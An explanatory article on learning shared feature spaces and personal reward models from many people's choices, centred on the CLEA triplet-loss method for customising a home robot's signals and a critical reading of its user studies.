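# Learning one feature space from many people's choices, and whether one reward model can serve users who disagree

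## What are features and rewards, and which of them can users share?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices. A person might pick the better of two chatbot replies, or one of several gestures for a household robot, and an algorithm searches for a scoring rule that would explain the choice. The system then acts to score well under that rule. Engineers use this method because people can recognise behaviour they like far more easily than they can write a rule for it. Most such systems learn from many people because few individuals have the patience to supply enough choices alone.

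However, people can differ in which aspects of a system's behaviour they attend to, or they can attend to the same aspects and want opposite things. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, describe a wheeled robot that finds misplaced items around the home. A long-time dog owner may think of the search as a game of fetch and expect a bark when the robot succeeds, while a person used to smart devices may expect a chime. Their method, CLEA, learns which aspects of a robot's behaviour matter to people from the behaviours they choose to try out. Learning whether a user wants the robot to bark requires a separate method.

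### Behaviours, features and rewards

In this literature, a behaviour is anything the system does that a person can judge as a whole, such as a movement, a sound, a video on a screen or a reply to a question. The computer stores each behaviour as a long recording. For Dennler and colleagues' robot, a video is a sequence of images, a sound is a spectrogram (a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment) and a head movement is a sequence of joint angles. A feature function, written Φ, turns the recording into a short list of numbers. One number might measure how dog-like the behaviour is, and another how machine-like it is. The space of all such lists is the feature space, and the distance between two behaviours in it represents how different they are.

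A reward model is a function, fitted to people's choices, that scores how good a behaviour is. A policy is the rule by which the system acts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of RLHF for language models. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Engineers fit a reward model to these marks, then train the policy to produce responses that earn high reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The standard form treats annotators as interchangeable, and when two of them mark the same pair differently, it treats the disagreement as noise around a common truth.

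An engineer could in principle skip Φ and fit the reward to the raw recording, but this would require a lot of data. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels holds 30,000 numbers, so even a reward with one weight per number has 30,000 weights to learn, and a few dozen choices from one person determine very few of them. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) reviewed over 100 papers on how robots represent their tasks in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. They accept that raw observations contain all the information a learner could want, but conclude that a robot may need an impractical amount of varied human data to use it. With less data, a flexible model learns accidental patterns in its training examples and fails when the setting changes.

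Raw numbers can also be similar for behaviors that people see as very different. Dennler and colleagues point out that gestures for fear and gestures for excitement have very similar joint angles, though people read them as nearly opposite.

A designer can write features by hand, such as "minimum distance to an obstacle". This makes the reward quick to learn, but the features never cover everything a user may care about. A neural network can instead learn features from recordings alone. Those features describe the recordings well but may miss what people notice in them. Human input at this stage generally helps, but it takes effort to provide. In one experiment that Bobu and colleagues recount, a person taught a robot features one at a time, which cut the mismatch with human features to a third of what raw observations gave. The advantage disappeared when the taught features were noisy.

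### From weights to choices

Given features, the simplest personal reward is a weighted sum:

R(x) = w · Φ(x) = w₁Φ₁(x) + w₂Φ₂(x) + …

Here x is a behaviour and w is one person's list of weights. A positive weight means the person likes the feature, a negative weight means they dislike it, and zero means they do not care. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving through Interaction* that the reward can stay a simple weighted sum, though this looks like a crude model of human taste, because Φ can be as complicated as one likes.

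Nobody observes a reward directly. To infer w from choices, researchers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

If two options have equal rewards, the person chooses each with probability one half. The larger the gap between the rewards, the more likely the person is to choose the option with the higher reward. Fitting a reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

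Suppose the item-finding robot can make two sounds, a bark with features Φ = (1,0) and a chime with features Φ = (0,1). Anna, the dog owner, has weights w = (2,0), so a bark gives her a reward of 2 and a chime gives her 0. The difference in reward is 2, so she chooses the bark with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Ben, who prefers sounds typical of a device, has w = (0,2). For him the difference is −2, so he chooses the bark with probability 0.12.

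The formula depends only on differences in reward, which limits what we can learn from any set of choices. A user with w = (0,−2), who is indifferent to barks and hates chimes, also picks the bark over the chime with probability 0.88, so bark-or-chime questions will never distinguish this user from Anna. Offering a choice between the bark and silence, which has Φ = (0,0), would distinguish them, because Anna picks the bark 88% of the time and the other user picks it half the time. The size of the weights also matters. With w = (4,0), Anna would choose the bark over the chime with probability 0.98, and an observer could describe the change either as a stronger preference or as less randomness in her choices.

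### Same features, opposite rewards

People can agree on features no matter how much their rewards differ. Anna and Ben agree about everything the feature space represents. Both hear a bark and a chime as different sounds, and both would put two similar barks close together, so one Φ works equally well for both of them. But the difference between the bark's features and the chime's, (1,−1), is worth +2 under Anna's weights and −2 under Ben's.

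*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial users by 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Each user either likes or dislikes each feature, so there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible users. They all share one feature space, although for every user there is another who disagrees on all 13 features.

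A reward model must be able to represent users with opposite preferences. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this on an artificial population in which some users preferred exactly what others rejected. They gave every user a personal weight on a single shared feature, which the algorithm had to learn. When the weights could not be negative, the model predicted choices no better than chance (51%) because it could not represent users who disliked the feature. Allowing negative weights raised accuracy to 89%, still with one feature. However, this population was built to disagree. On two datasets of real people's preferences about chatbot replies, Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from personal weights over a common reward, so the size of such disagreements in practice has to be measured.

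### Four ways to divide what users share

A designer who has choices from many people must decide whether those people will share a feature space, and then whether they will share a reward. Most work in the field uses one of four combinations of these decisions.

| Design | Feature space | Reward | Choices that the designer pools | What a new user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for all | Shared | One | Everyone's | Nothing |
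| Group rewards | Shared | One per cluster of similar users | Everyone's for the features, the cluster's for the reward | Enough choices to find the right cluster |
| Personal rewards | Shared | One per person | Everyone's for the features, nobody else's for the weights | Enough choices to fit a few weights |
| Everything separate | One per person | One per person | None | Enough choices to learn features and weights |

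Standard RLHF learns one reward for all users, so it needs no record of which annotator made which choice. Barreto and colleagues observe that this amounts to assuming a single user whose preferences are the population's average. The assumption is useful when people agree, because they show that a model able to tell users apart may then need more examples to do equally well. But the average may not match anyone's preferences when people disagree. For example, if Anna and Ben contribute the same number of choices, barks are chosen half the time and the two sounds end up with equal rewards.

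**Group rewards.** *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) describes the simplest version of group rewards, in which users fall into clusters and everyone in a cluster has the same weights. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that real members of a cluster would differ a little.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, apply the design to simulated walking robots, with users who label short stretches of movement good or bad. They first train a network on everyone's recordings, without the labels, to predict how the robot's state will change from one moment to the next, which yields the shared features. An algorithm then alternates between assigning each user to the cluster whose reward best explains that user's labels and refitting each cluster's reward to its members' labels. The refitting also gives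 a little weight to users outside the cluster, so that the reward of a small cluster does not overfit to its few members.

Assigning a new user to a cluster can take very few choices if the clusters already exist and lie far apart. Suppose one cluster has Anna's weights and another has Ben's. Each time the new user chooses a bark over a chime, the odds in favour of Anna's cluster are multiplied by 0.88/0.12, about 7.4, so three such choices turn even odds into roughly 400 to 1. If the clusters overlapped, many more choices would be needed. Kim and colleagues also give a practical reason to keep the number of rewards small. Each reward yields its own policy, which somebody must validate before release. Their example is the powered leg exoskeleton, which US regulators class as a medical device.

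In personal rewards, the features stay fixed once learned and only the weights vary between users. *FaST* (2025), a method for personalising language models, learns nothing about a user except one weight per feature, so with two features Anna would need two weights.

Barreto and colleagues first learn the features from many raters' choices, each labelled with an anonymous rater ID. For a new user, they fit only the weights, using logistic regression, a standard statistical method that works reliably with little data. With ten choices from each new artificial user, their model predicted further choices correctly about 70% of the time. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that they need 10 to 20 answers from each user. They keep the number low by choosing each question to reduce uncertainty about the user's weights. Fifteen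 questions chosen this way were as effective as more than forty random ones.

A system can also combine group and personal rewards. In a simulated tutoring service, *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) starts each new user with a mixture of user types estimated from earlier sessions. It then adjusts to the individual over 24 choices, which can override the starting estimate.

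**When each person has separate features and a separate reward**, one person's choices don't help the system learn anyone else's reward. Shenfeld and colleagues compared a separate reward model for each user with their shared design and found that the separate models needed about 25 times as much data to perform equally well. Language models simulated most of the users in these experiments, so the ratio is better read as an order of magnitude than as a figure for human beings. Kim and colleagues raise a related worry about robots, that a reward fitted to one person is unstable when that person provides few labels and some are mistaken. The advantage of the separate design is that no one else's choices determine which features a person's model has.

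### What a missing feature costs

That advantage is real, because a shared space can lack something a user cares about. Suppose a light sleeper cares only about how loud the robot is, but the feature space records only barks and chimes, not loudness. A loud bark and a soft bark both have Φ = (1,0). Any reward computed only from Φ, whether by a weighted sum or a large neural network, must give them the same score. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the soft bark a one-half chance of being chosen over the loud one, no matter how many times the light sleeper chooses it.

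Worse, the choices can mislead the robot. If the barks on offer happen to be louder than the chimes, the light sleeper will keep picking chimes, the fitted weights will look like Ben's, and the robot may then play a loud chime at midnight. Bobu and colleagues trace errors of this sort to a mismatch between the features the person uses to choose and the features the robot uses to interpret the choice. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a robot in this position may learn a completely different and undesired behaviour. Group rewards do not help, because the light sleeper lands in Ben's cluster, and neither does a personal reward on the same two features. The only remedy is to add loudness to Φ.

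A reward model can also lack features because of how the designer pools the data. Barreto and colleagues took a reward model that had learned from everyone's choices without telling raters apart, kept its features, and fitted personal weights on top. For their artificial users, this did no better than the single reward, probably because a feature that half the raters like and half dislike has no net effect on the pooled choices, so training doesn't lead the network to represent it. If so, the features most likely to be lost are the ones people disagree about, which are the ones personal weights would need.

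Enlarging the feature space adds more weights to estimate for each person, and irrelevant features make the model more likely to fit accidental patterns. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little improvement beyond six shared functions. Barreto and colleagues note that with too many features and too flexible a network, the model may in effect become a separate reward model for each rater, even though the raters nominally share a feature space.

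## How does a triplet loss turn many people's choices into one feature space?

If a pooled reward model loses the features people disagree about, a shared feature space must be learned another way. CLEA learns the space, Φ, before anyone fits a reward, by comparing behaviours people tried out with behaviours they passed over, in triplets.

### Asking people which behaviours are alike

Researchers used three-way comparisons to map human perception long before they used them on robots. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, asked a crowd questions of the form "is object a more similar to b or to c?" Their algorithm used only the answers to give each object a position in a space where similar objects lie close together. The positions captured whether a necktie was striped and whether a letter was a vowel, although no question had mentioned stripes or vowels.

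The crowd kernel gives each object its own point, as *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information* (2015) points out, so a new object has no position until somebody compares it with the others. This is a problem for a robot, which has to judge behaviours nobody has seen yet. In *Deep metric learning using Triplet network*, Hoffer and Ailon (2014) instead trained a deep neural network on comparisons of distance, which can then compute a position for any input. *Hierarchical Annotation of Images with Two-Alternative-Forced-Choice Metric Learning* (2019) later trained this kind of network on people's forced choices between images.

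*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to robot movements. A participant watches three movements of a robot arm and picks the two that are most alike. The participant may pair two movements with quite different paths because both stay close to the table and far from a laptop. The answer is evidence of what the participant attends to, and nobody has to put the feature into words. In principle, the answer doesn't depend on what the participant wants.

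Ten participants answered 100 of these questions each, and the researchers trained one network on all 1,000 answers. Its features predicted the arm's true distances from the table and the laptop about twice as well as those of an untrained network. The researchers also left out each participant's answers in turn and fitted that person's reward on features learned from the other nine. This made almost no difference, so people could use a feature space learned entirely from others' answers. The result is encouraging for shared features, but some of the agreement must come from the researchers having told participants which two features mattered. Some participants also struggled when both features changed at once, because they had to decide which one counted for more.

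Questions about similarity have an advantage over questions about preference when many people share the work. In one simulation, Bobu and colleagues tried to learn features from a fixed number of answers about preference. When they spread the answers over 50 simulated people with different rewards, the features came out worse than those of an untrained network, since each reward had too few answers behind it. Answers about similarity don't have to be divided among different rewards, but many are still needed. With a simulated arm, 100 answers gave no advantage over an untrained network, and the method clearly beat the alternatives only when it had many more. Even after a person answers hundreds of these questions, the robot still hasn't learned how that person wants it to behave.

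### Watching what people try instead

CLEA gets its comparisons from people customising a robot for their own use. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić had 25 people customise the item-finding robot, a model called Kuri. Each person designed signals for four situations: the robot is idle, it is searching, it has an item, or it has information for the user. The signals used pictures on a screen, sounds and movements. Participants had no time limit, and afterwards they used the robot they had customised.

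A person designing a signal sees a menu of about 100 behaviours, tries a few that look promising and ignores the rest. Each try is called an exploratory action. These choices divide the menu into tried and ignored behaviours, even though the person doesn't label anything.

CLEA treats this division as a judgement of similarity. If Anna tries a bark and a howl but ignores a chime, CLEA assumes that the bark and the howl are more alike than either is to the chime. The three sounds form a triplet, with the bark and the howl as the anchor and the positive, and the chime as the negative. Two ignored behaviours can also be the anchor and the positive, with a behaviour the person tried as the negative.

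This inference is weaker than SIRL's, because nobody asked Anna whether the sounds were alike. She might have tried a bark and a chime to hear the contrast. Pairs of sounds she ignored are even weaker evidence of similarity, since she may have passed over one because it was shrill and another because she never scrolled down to it. For CLEA to work, the behaviours a person tries must, over many menus, have more in common than a random selection would.

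A single menu yields many triplets. If someone tries 10 behaviours out of 100, the tried behaviours form 45 pairs, and combining each pair with each of the 90 ignored behaviours gives 4,050 triplets. The ignored behaviours form 4,005 pairs, and combining each of those with each of the 10 tried behaviours gives another 40,050.

Other researchers had also found ways to get many triplets from each human response. *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons* (2014) describes a screen on which people chose 4 images of food out of 16. For $5.10, 408 such screens produced 19,199 triplets, while collecting random triplets one at a time produced only 408 for the same money. The map made from those 408 triplets was much messier, with a steak among the desserts. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, asked a person to sort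 the movement patterns of simulated robot swarms into classes. They then built thousands of triplets, each with two members of one class and a negative from another.

CLEA in effect sorts each menu into two classes, which apply only to that menu. The 44,100 triplets therefore carry far less information than 44,100 separate answers would, because they all come from one such division of 100 behaviours.

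### The loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a network is doing, and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. The triplet loss depends on the squared distance between two behaviours in the feature space:

d(x, y) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖²

To compute it, subtract one list of features from the other, square each difference and add up the squares. For an anchor A, a positive P and a negative N, the loss is

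L(A, P, N) = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

The number α is the margin. If the negative is at least α farther from the anchor than the positive is, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. Otherwise, the loss is the amount by which the difference between the two distances falls short of α.

Because the anchor and the positive come from the same part of the menu, it is arbitrary which of them is the anchor. CLEA therefore adds a second term with the two swapped, as SIRL did before it:

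L(A, P, N) + L(P, A, N)

Suppose α = 0.1, with the bark as anchor, the howl as positive and the chime as negative. The network currently puts the bark and the howl at a squared distance of 0.2, the bark and the chime at 0.5, and the howl and the chime at 0.25. The two terms are

max(0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1, 0) = 0

max(0.2 − 0.25 + 0.1, 0) = 0.05

If the bark were the only anchor, training would have nothing to correct, even though the howl is almost as close to the chime as it is to the bark. The second term penalizes this. It would fall to zero if the distance between the howl and the chime grew to 0.3, or if the distance between the bark and the howl shrank to 0.15.

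Gradient descent, the standard procedure for reducing a loss in small steps, does some of both. If the three points could move freely, a step would pull the bark towards the howl, push the chime away from the howl, and shift the howl in the direction from the chime to the bark. But training can only change the weights of the network Φ, so other recordings that resemble these three move too, which is how a sound that nobody has tried can still get a sensible position.

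If the margin α were zero, the network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every behaviour the same features, which would make all distances zero. With α = 0.1, that solution has a loss of 0.2 per triplet. The margin has no fixed meaning, though, because the network can change the scale of the feature space. Doubling every feature in the example multiplies the squared distances by four, so the second term becomes max(0.8 − 1.0 + 0.1, 0) = 0 and the loss falls to zero, although the sounds keep the same relative positions. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić tested seven margins between 0.01 and 10 and chose 0.1 for pictures and sounds and 2 for movements.

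The loss depends only on distances, so rotating the whole space doesn't change it. We should therefore not expect the first number on a behaviour's list to measure how dog-like it is, even when dog-like and machine-like sounds lie far apart. This is not a problem for a personal reward that is a weighted sum, because rotating the weights in the same way gives every behaviour the same score as before. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler and colleagues take Φ as given and list contrastive learning (the family of methods that includes the triplet loss) as one way to obtain it.

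### Training on everyone's menus

The researchers put all the menus that all participants saw into one list, each divided into its tried and ignored parts. Training then runs as follows:

1. Start with random weights in Φ, or with a network that someone has already trained.
2. Pick a menu from the list.
3. Toss a fair coin. On heads, draw the anchor and the positive from the tried part and the negative from the ignored part. On tails, draw the anchor and the positive from the ignored part and the negative from the tried part.
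4. Compute the two terms, add them, and adjust the weights of Φ to reduce the sum.
5. Repeat until the loss stops falling.

The coin keeps the ignored behaviours from swamping the rest. On a menu with 10 tried behaviours out of 100, only about 9% of the possible triplets contain a tried pair, but the coin gives them half the draws. Apart from this reweighting, the procedure minimises

Σ over all menus Σ over the menu's triplets [L(A, P, N) + L(P, A, N)]

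People probably know what they want better near the end of a search than at the start, so the researchers also tried giving later exploratory actions more weight. They compared how quickly a system could learn users' weights from each version's features. The weighted version did better in 23 of 45 comparisons and worse in 22, so the order of the actions doesn't seem to matter much. They trained a separate network for each signal, so people share one feature space for "searching" sounds, for example, and a different one for "idle" sounds.

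The triplet loss trains Φ only to separate what people tried from what they ignored. If nobody's choices separate loud barks from soft ones, Φ can give both the same features without increasing the loss, and the light sleeper will again have no way to ask for quiet. One remedy is to train an autoencoder at the same time. This adds a second network, the decoder, which is trained to rebuild the original recording from the features alone, and the error in the rebuilt recording is added to the loss. To rebuild both loud and soft barks correctly, the decoder needs features that contain loudness. The features will also tend to contain things that nobody cares about, such as the background colour of a picture, and these take up room in a short list of numbers.

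A variational autoencoder adds one more term to the loss, which penalises the features in each batch of training examples for departing from a standard normal distribution. This keeps the features centred on zero with a similar spread in every direction, so the network can no longer satisfy the margin just by stretching the space. The designer has to choose how much weight to give this penalty relative to the triplet loss. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić used a weight of 1 for pictures and 10 for sounds and movements.

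Rebuilding the recording does not always help. In a related test, Bobu and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder first and then continued training with similarity answers. This helped in a small grid world, where 19 numbers described a movement. With the simulated arm, where describing a movement took 2,037 numbers, the features were better when training began from scratch.

### A loss without users

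No person appears anywhere in this sum. Each entry in the list holds what somebody tried and what they ignored, without saying who it was. The loss has no variable for a user and no measure of how similar two users are. It also never draws a triplet from two different menus, so it never directly compares a sound on Anna's menu with one that appeared only on Ben's. Even so, behaviours that appeal to like-minded people can end up close together. Suppose Anna, Ben and two more users, Cara and Dev, each see a menu of three sounds:

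| Person | Tried | Ignored | What the triplet requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Bark, howl | Chime | Bark and howl closer to each other than to the chime |
| Cara | Howl, whimper | Chime | Howl and whimper closer to each other than to the chime |
| Ben | Chime, beep | Bark | Chime and beep closer to each other than to the bark |
| Dev | Beep | Bark, howl | Bark and howl closer to each other than to the beep |

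A single feature can satisfy all four, for example with the bark at 0, the howl at 0.1, the whimper at 0.2, the chime at 1 and the beep at 1.1. The tightest comparison is on Cara's menu, where the squared distance is 0.01 between the howl and the whimper and 0.64 between the whimper and the chime. The difference of 0.63 is well above a margin of 0.1, so every term in the loss is zero.

The bark and the whimper are now close together, although they never appeared on the same menu and no triplet compares them. Each has to be near the howl, so the distance between them cannot exceed the sum of their distances to it. Anna and Cara's similar tastes affect the space only because both tried the howl. If they had tried no sound in common, the loss would not have pulled the bark towards the whimper, though the network might still have placed the two sounds close together if their recordings were alike.

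The loss is summed over menus, so pairs that many people try together shape the feature space much more than combinations that appeal to only a few. If fifty people try the bark and the howl together and one person tries the bark and the beep together, the first pair contributes about fifty times as many triplets.

Dev tried only the beep, yet his triplet pairs the bark with the howl, just as Anna's does. A dog lover who saw Dev's menu, tried the bark and the howl and ignored the beep would have produced the same triplet. For a menu of any size, swapping the tried and ignored parts leaves the training data unchanged, because the coin treats both parts alike. Opposite choices from the same menu therefore reinforce each other in CLEA, whereas they would cancel out in a pooled reward model.

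People must, however, group the items on a menu in the same way. If someone with Anna's menu tried the howl and the chime because both were soft, and ignored a loud bark, no feature space could satisfy both that person's triplet and Anna's.

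## Did the learned space help new users express their preferences?

Real people may not group behaviours consistently enough for a shared space to work. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić tested this by learning feature spaces from one set of people and using them to model the preferences of another.

### Twenty-five people customise a robot

The 25 people who customised the Kuri robot chose from 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. They were students at the local university, and each received a ten-minute introduction. After designing the four signals, they used the robot while solving a word search. Three of the ten words were missing from the puzzle's list and appeared only on labels on a stapler, a salt shaker and a doorstop, which the robot helped participants find. The stapler was too big for the robot's backpack, so Kuri had to signal that it had information and get the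 participant to walk over.

While designing a signal, participants could browse the menus or answer queries, in which the system proposed some behaviours and asked for a preference. They averaged 72.72 exploratory actions, at about 9 seconds each, and 15.32 query answers, at about 27 seconds each, so a person could try three behaviours in the time it took to answer one query. Each exploratory action is only indirect evidence of a preference, so the difference in speed doesn't make exploring three times as informative. But people took these actions anyway while getting a robot they liked. The researchers kept the query answers out of the training data and used them to choose settings such as the margin.

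People decided what to try by looking at summaries: one frame of a video, the spectrogram of a sound, or a graph of joint angles for a movement. CLEA's learning about sounds therefore depends partly on what students can read from a spectrogram. The researchers report that participants could interpret the summaries, but suggest that descriptions in words might work better. They also warn that people who already know a robot may explore less, which would leave CLEA with less to learn from.

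### Forty-two new people rank behaviours

In the second study, 42 new people each ranked behaviours of one kind for one signal, such as sounds for "searching". Each person ranked five behaviours from best to worst, and did this ten times. A ranking of five contains ten pairwise choices, so each person supplied 100 choices.

The researchers filled each place in a ranking by randomly choosing a signal that someone in the first study had settled on and one of the feature spaces, then showing the behaviour nearest to that signal in that space. The fifth and tenth rankings instead brought back the winners of earlier ones, so the top behaviour in the tenth was the person's overall favourite. The CLEA space had supplied the favourite in 16 of the 42 cases. Chance would account for about seven, since the paper counts six spaces in this draw. No other space differed significantly from chance.

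The researchers compared seven ways of obtaining features. The simplest was an untrained network with random weights, which cannot pick up accidental patterns from training data. The second used large pretrained networks, X-CLIP for videos and head movements and AST for sounds. An autoencoder (AE) and a variational autoencoder (VAE) learned from the robot's recordings alone. The last three used exploratory actions: CLEA by itself, CLEA+AE and CLEA+VAE.

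The four criteria for judging these spaces come from the survey by Bobu, Peng and colleagues. A feature space is complete if it contains everything needed to reproduce a person's choices, and simple if a weighted sum of the features can reproduce them. It is minimal if a short list of numbers is enough, and explainable if existing tools can help people understand it.

### Completeness

The researchers measured completeness by fitting a separate reward for each person. They trained a small neural network, with 128 features as its input, on 70% of the person's choices and counted how many of the other 30% it predicted correctly. Guessing would get half of them right.

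CLEA+AE was the most accurate for videos and sounds, at about 97% and 94%. For head movements, CLEA+AE, CLEA and the random network tied for the highest accuracy, and the researchers found no significant differences between any of the methods after correcting for the number of comparisons.

An accuracy of 97% is easier to reach than it sounds, because the fifth and tenth rankings reuse behaviours from earlier ones. A test choice can therefore involve behaviours that were also in the training data. If the researchers split the data by pairs rather than by whole rankings, the overlap would be even greater. A network trained on "bark above howl" and "howl above chime" can predict "bark above chime" without learning anything about sounds in general.

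The appendix compares CLEA+AE with a reward learned directly from the raw recordings, again separately for each person:

| Input to the reward | Videos | Sounds | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEA+AE features, held fixed | 0.973 | 0.940 | 0.971 |
| Raw recordings | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.569 |

For head movements, the advantage of shared features over the raw-input method comes from holding the features fixed, so it is little evidence for the value of other people's exploratory actions. The raw-input method starts with the same kind of random network that tied for best in the main test, then adjusts all its weights to one person's few choices. It overfits so badly that it does barely better than guessing. Keeping the random network's weights fixed would have avoided this.

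The results for videos and sounds are better evidence for CLEA, because CLEA+AE also beat the random network there. But it beat learning from raw input by less than four percentage points, and learning from raw input beat using features learned from recordings alone.

### Simplicity and minimality

To measure simplicity, the researchers fitted each person's reward as a weighted sum. They started with every possible direction of the weights w equally likely, then used the Bradley-Terry model to update these probabilities after each choice. They compared the estimated weights with a "true" set:

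alignment = (w_est · w_true) / (‖w_est‖ ‖w_true‖)

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Averaging the alignment over 100 pairwise choices gives higher scores to methods that learn early.

The researchers tried feature spaces of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 numbers for each of the three kinds of behaviour. CLEA-based spaces scored highest in 13 of these 15 comparisons. CLEA+VAE won ten of these, CLEA+AE two and CLEA alone one. In the other two comparisons, the VAE scored highest for videos with a 16-number space, and the AE scored highest for head movements with a 32-number space.

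For minimality, they looked only at the smallest spaces, those with eight numbers:

| Feature learner | Videos | Sounds | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pretrained | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| AE | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| VAE | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| CLEA | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| CLEA+AE | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| CLEA+VAE | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

A different CLEA-based space scored highest in each column. CLEA+VAE was far ahead for sounds but close to useless for head movements. CLEA alone did best on movements but captured almost nothing about people's preferences for videos. The plain VAE, which uses no human input, did reasonably well on all three. The researchers acknowledge that a designer with a new kind of behaviour would have to test several versions to find the right one.

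The alignment measure also has a problem. Nobody knows a person's true weights, so the researchers used the features of the person's favourite behaviour instead. Suppose Anna's weights are (2,0) and her favourite sound is the bark, with features (1,0). The two lists point in the same direction, so the alignment is 1. If we add 10 to the second feature of every sound, the bark becomes (1,10) and the chime becomes (0,11). The differences between sounds stay the same, so Anna's weights predict the same choices, but the alignment falls to 0.10.

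CLEA's loss does not determine this kind of shift, or a rotation. A low alignment score can therefore mean that the features omit what a person cares about, or merely that the space is off-centre. The VAE's pull towards zero may partly explain why CLEA+VAE did so well. But CLEA+VAE was the weakest of the three CLEA versions on completeness, with accuracies of about 81% for videos and 80% for sounds.

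The exact scores also deserve less trust than the number of wins suggests, because a second table in the appendix gives different values for the same spaces. For head movements with 64 numbers, for example, CLEA+AE scores 0.207 in one table and 0.396 in the other, while the winning score in the first table was 0.373. The researchers explain in the appendix that differences in alignment are always statistically significant in the simulation because they can rerun it as often as necessary, but extra runs make the averages more precise without adding people to the study.

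### Explainability and noise

One way to explain a prediction about an unfamiliar behaviour is to show a familiar example close to it in the feature space. The researchers therefore measured the cosine similarity between each new person's favourite signal and the nearest one designed in the first study. CLEA had the highest similarity for videos and sounds, and CLEA+VAE had the highest for head movements.

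This is weak evidence that people would find the examples helpful, because the study didn't ask anyone to judge them. The procedure is also biased toward whichever space supplied the favourites. If CLEA supplied a behaviour because it was close to a first-study signal in the CLEA space, and a participant chose it as their favourite, that favourite already has a close example in that space. CLEA supplied more favourites than chance would predict, so this bias could explain some of its lead.

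The nearest neighbours are easier to interpret. For a picture of a robot that someone had chosen for the idle signal, the neighbours in the self-supervised spaces (those trained on recordings alone) were images with a similar composition, while those in CLEA-based spaces were other robots or images that flashed in a similar way. For "searching", the neighbours of a map in CLEA-based spaces were other map-like images. For "has an item", the neighbours in CLEA-based spaces were containers, while those in the self-supervised spaces had nothing to do with holding something. These are a few selected examples, but they show the kind of similarity the method is supposed to capture.

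The researchers also added random noise to the features to imitate errors in placing a new behaviour. When each behaviour was described by eight numbers, CLEA+AE was the least sensitive to noise for videos and sounds, and CLEA performed best for head movements at every noise level.

### Who shared the features

The second group had no part in training the feature spaces, so the results are evidence that features can transfer between people. But both groups were students at one university, with median ages of 25 and 24. A space that works for other students may lack a feature that matters to an older person or to someone who cannot see the screen well. The researchers recorded participants' gender and ethnicity but don't report results by either. An average accuracy of 97% could hide poor accuracy for someone like the light sleeper, whose preferences depend on a feature that few others care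 about.

In every test, the researchers fitted a separate reward for each person, using only that person's choices. They never fitted one reward to the pooled choices of people who disagreed. If half the new participants had loved barks and the other half had hated them, the measured accuracy could still have been high. The studies tested shared features, and a single reward for all 42 people might have done much worse.

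### Searching a space for what one person wants

Even with good features, a robot has to decide which behaviours to show someone next. Dennler and colleagues address this in *Improving through Interaction* with the algorithm CMA-ES-IG (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy with Information Gain). It searches an existing feature space using one person's rankings.

CMA-ES-IG combines two older methods. The first chooses behaviours whose ranking should reveal the most about the person's weights, by maximising

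H(ranking | current estimate) − E_w[H(ranking | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E_w is an average over the weights the person might have. The first term is largest when the behaviours look equally good under the robot's current estimate. The second is smallest when the person would find the behaviours easy to rank whatever their weights, which requires the behaviours' features to be far apart.

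This is an efficient way to learn, but it frustrates the user. Once the robot has learned that Anna likes dog-like sounds, it learns most from comparisons between equally dog-like sounds. Those sounds need not be very dog-like, so Anna may keep hearing ones she doesn't much want even as the robot's estimate improves.

The second method, CMA-ES, samples behaviours from a cloud of points in the feature space and moves the cloud towards those the person ranks highly. The suggestions get better over time, but many come from near the centre of the cloud and are hard to tell apart.

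CMA-ES-IG keeps the moving cloud and spreads out the suggestions:

1. Draw many points from the cloud, which is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance C.
2. Divide the points into as many clusters as there are behaviours to show, and take the centre of each cluster.
3. Show the person the behaviours at these centres and ask for a ranking.
4. Update the estimate of the person's weights using the ranking.
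5. Move μ towards the higher-ranked behaviours, and adjust C to explore further in directions that have led to improvement.
6. Repeat until the person is satisfied.

Step 4 extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. With Anna's weights of (2,0), a bark has a reward of 2, while a chime and silence each have 0. She puts the bark first with probability e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or 0.79, and then the chime ahead of silence with probability one half. The probability of the full ranking is the product, about 0.39.

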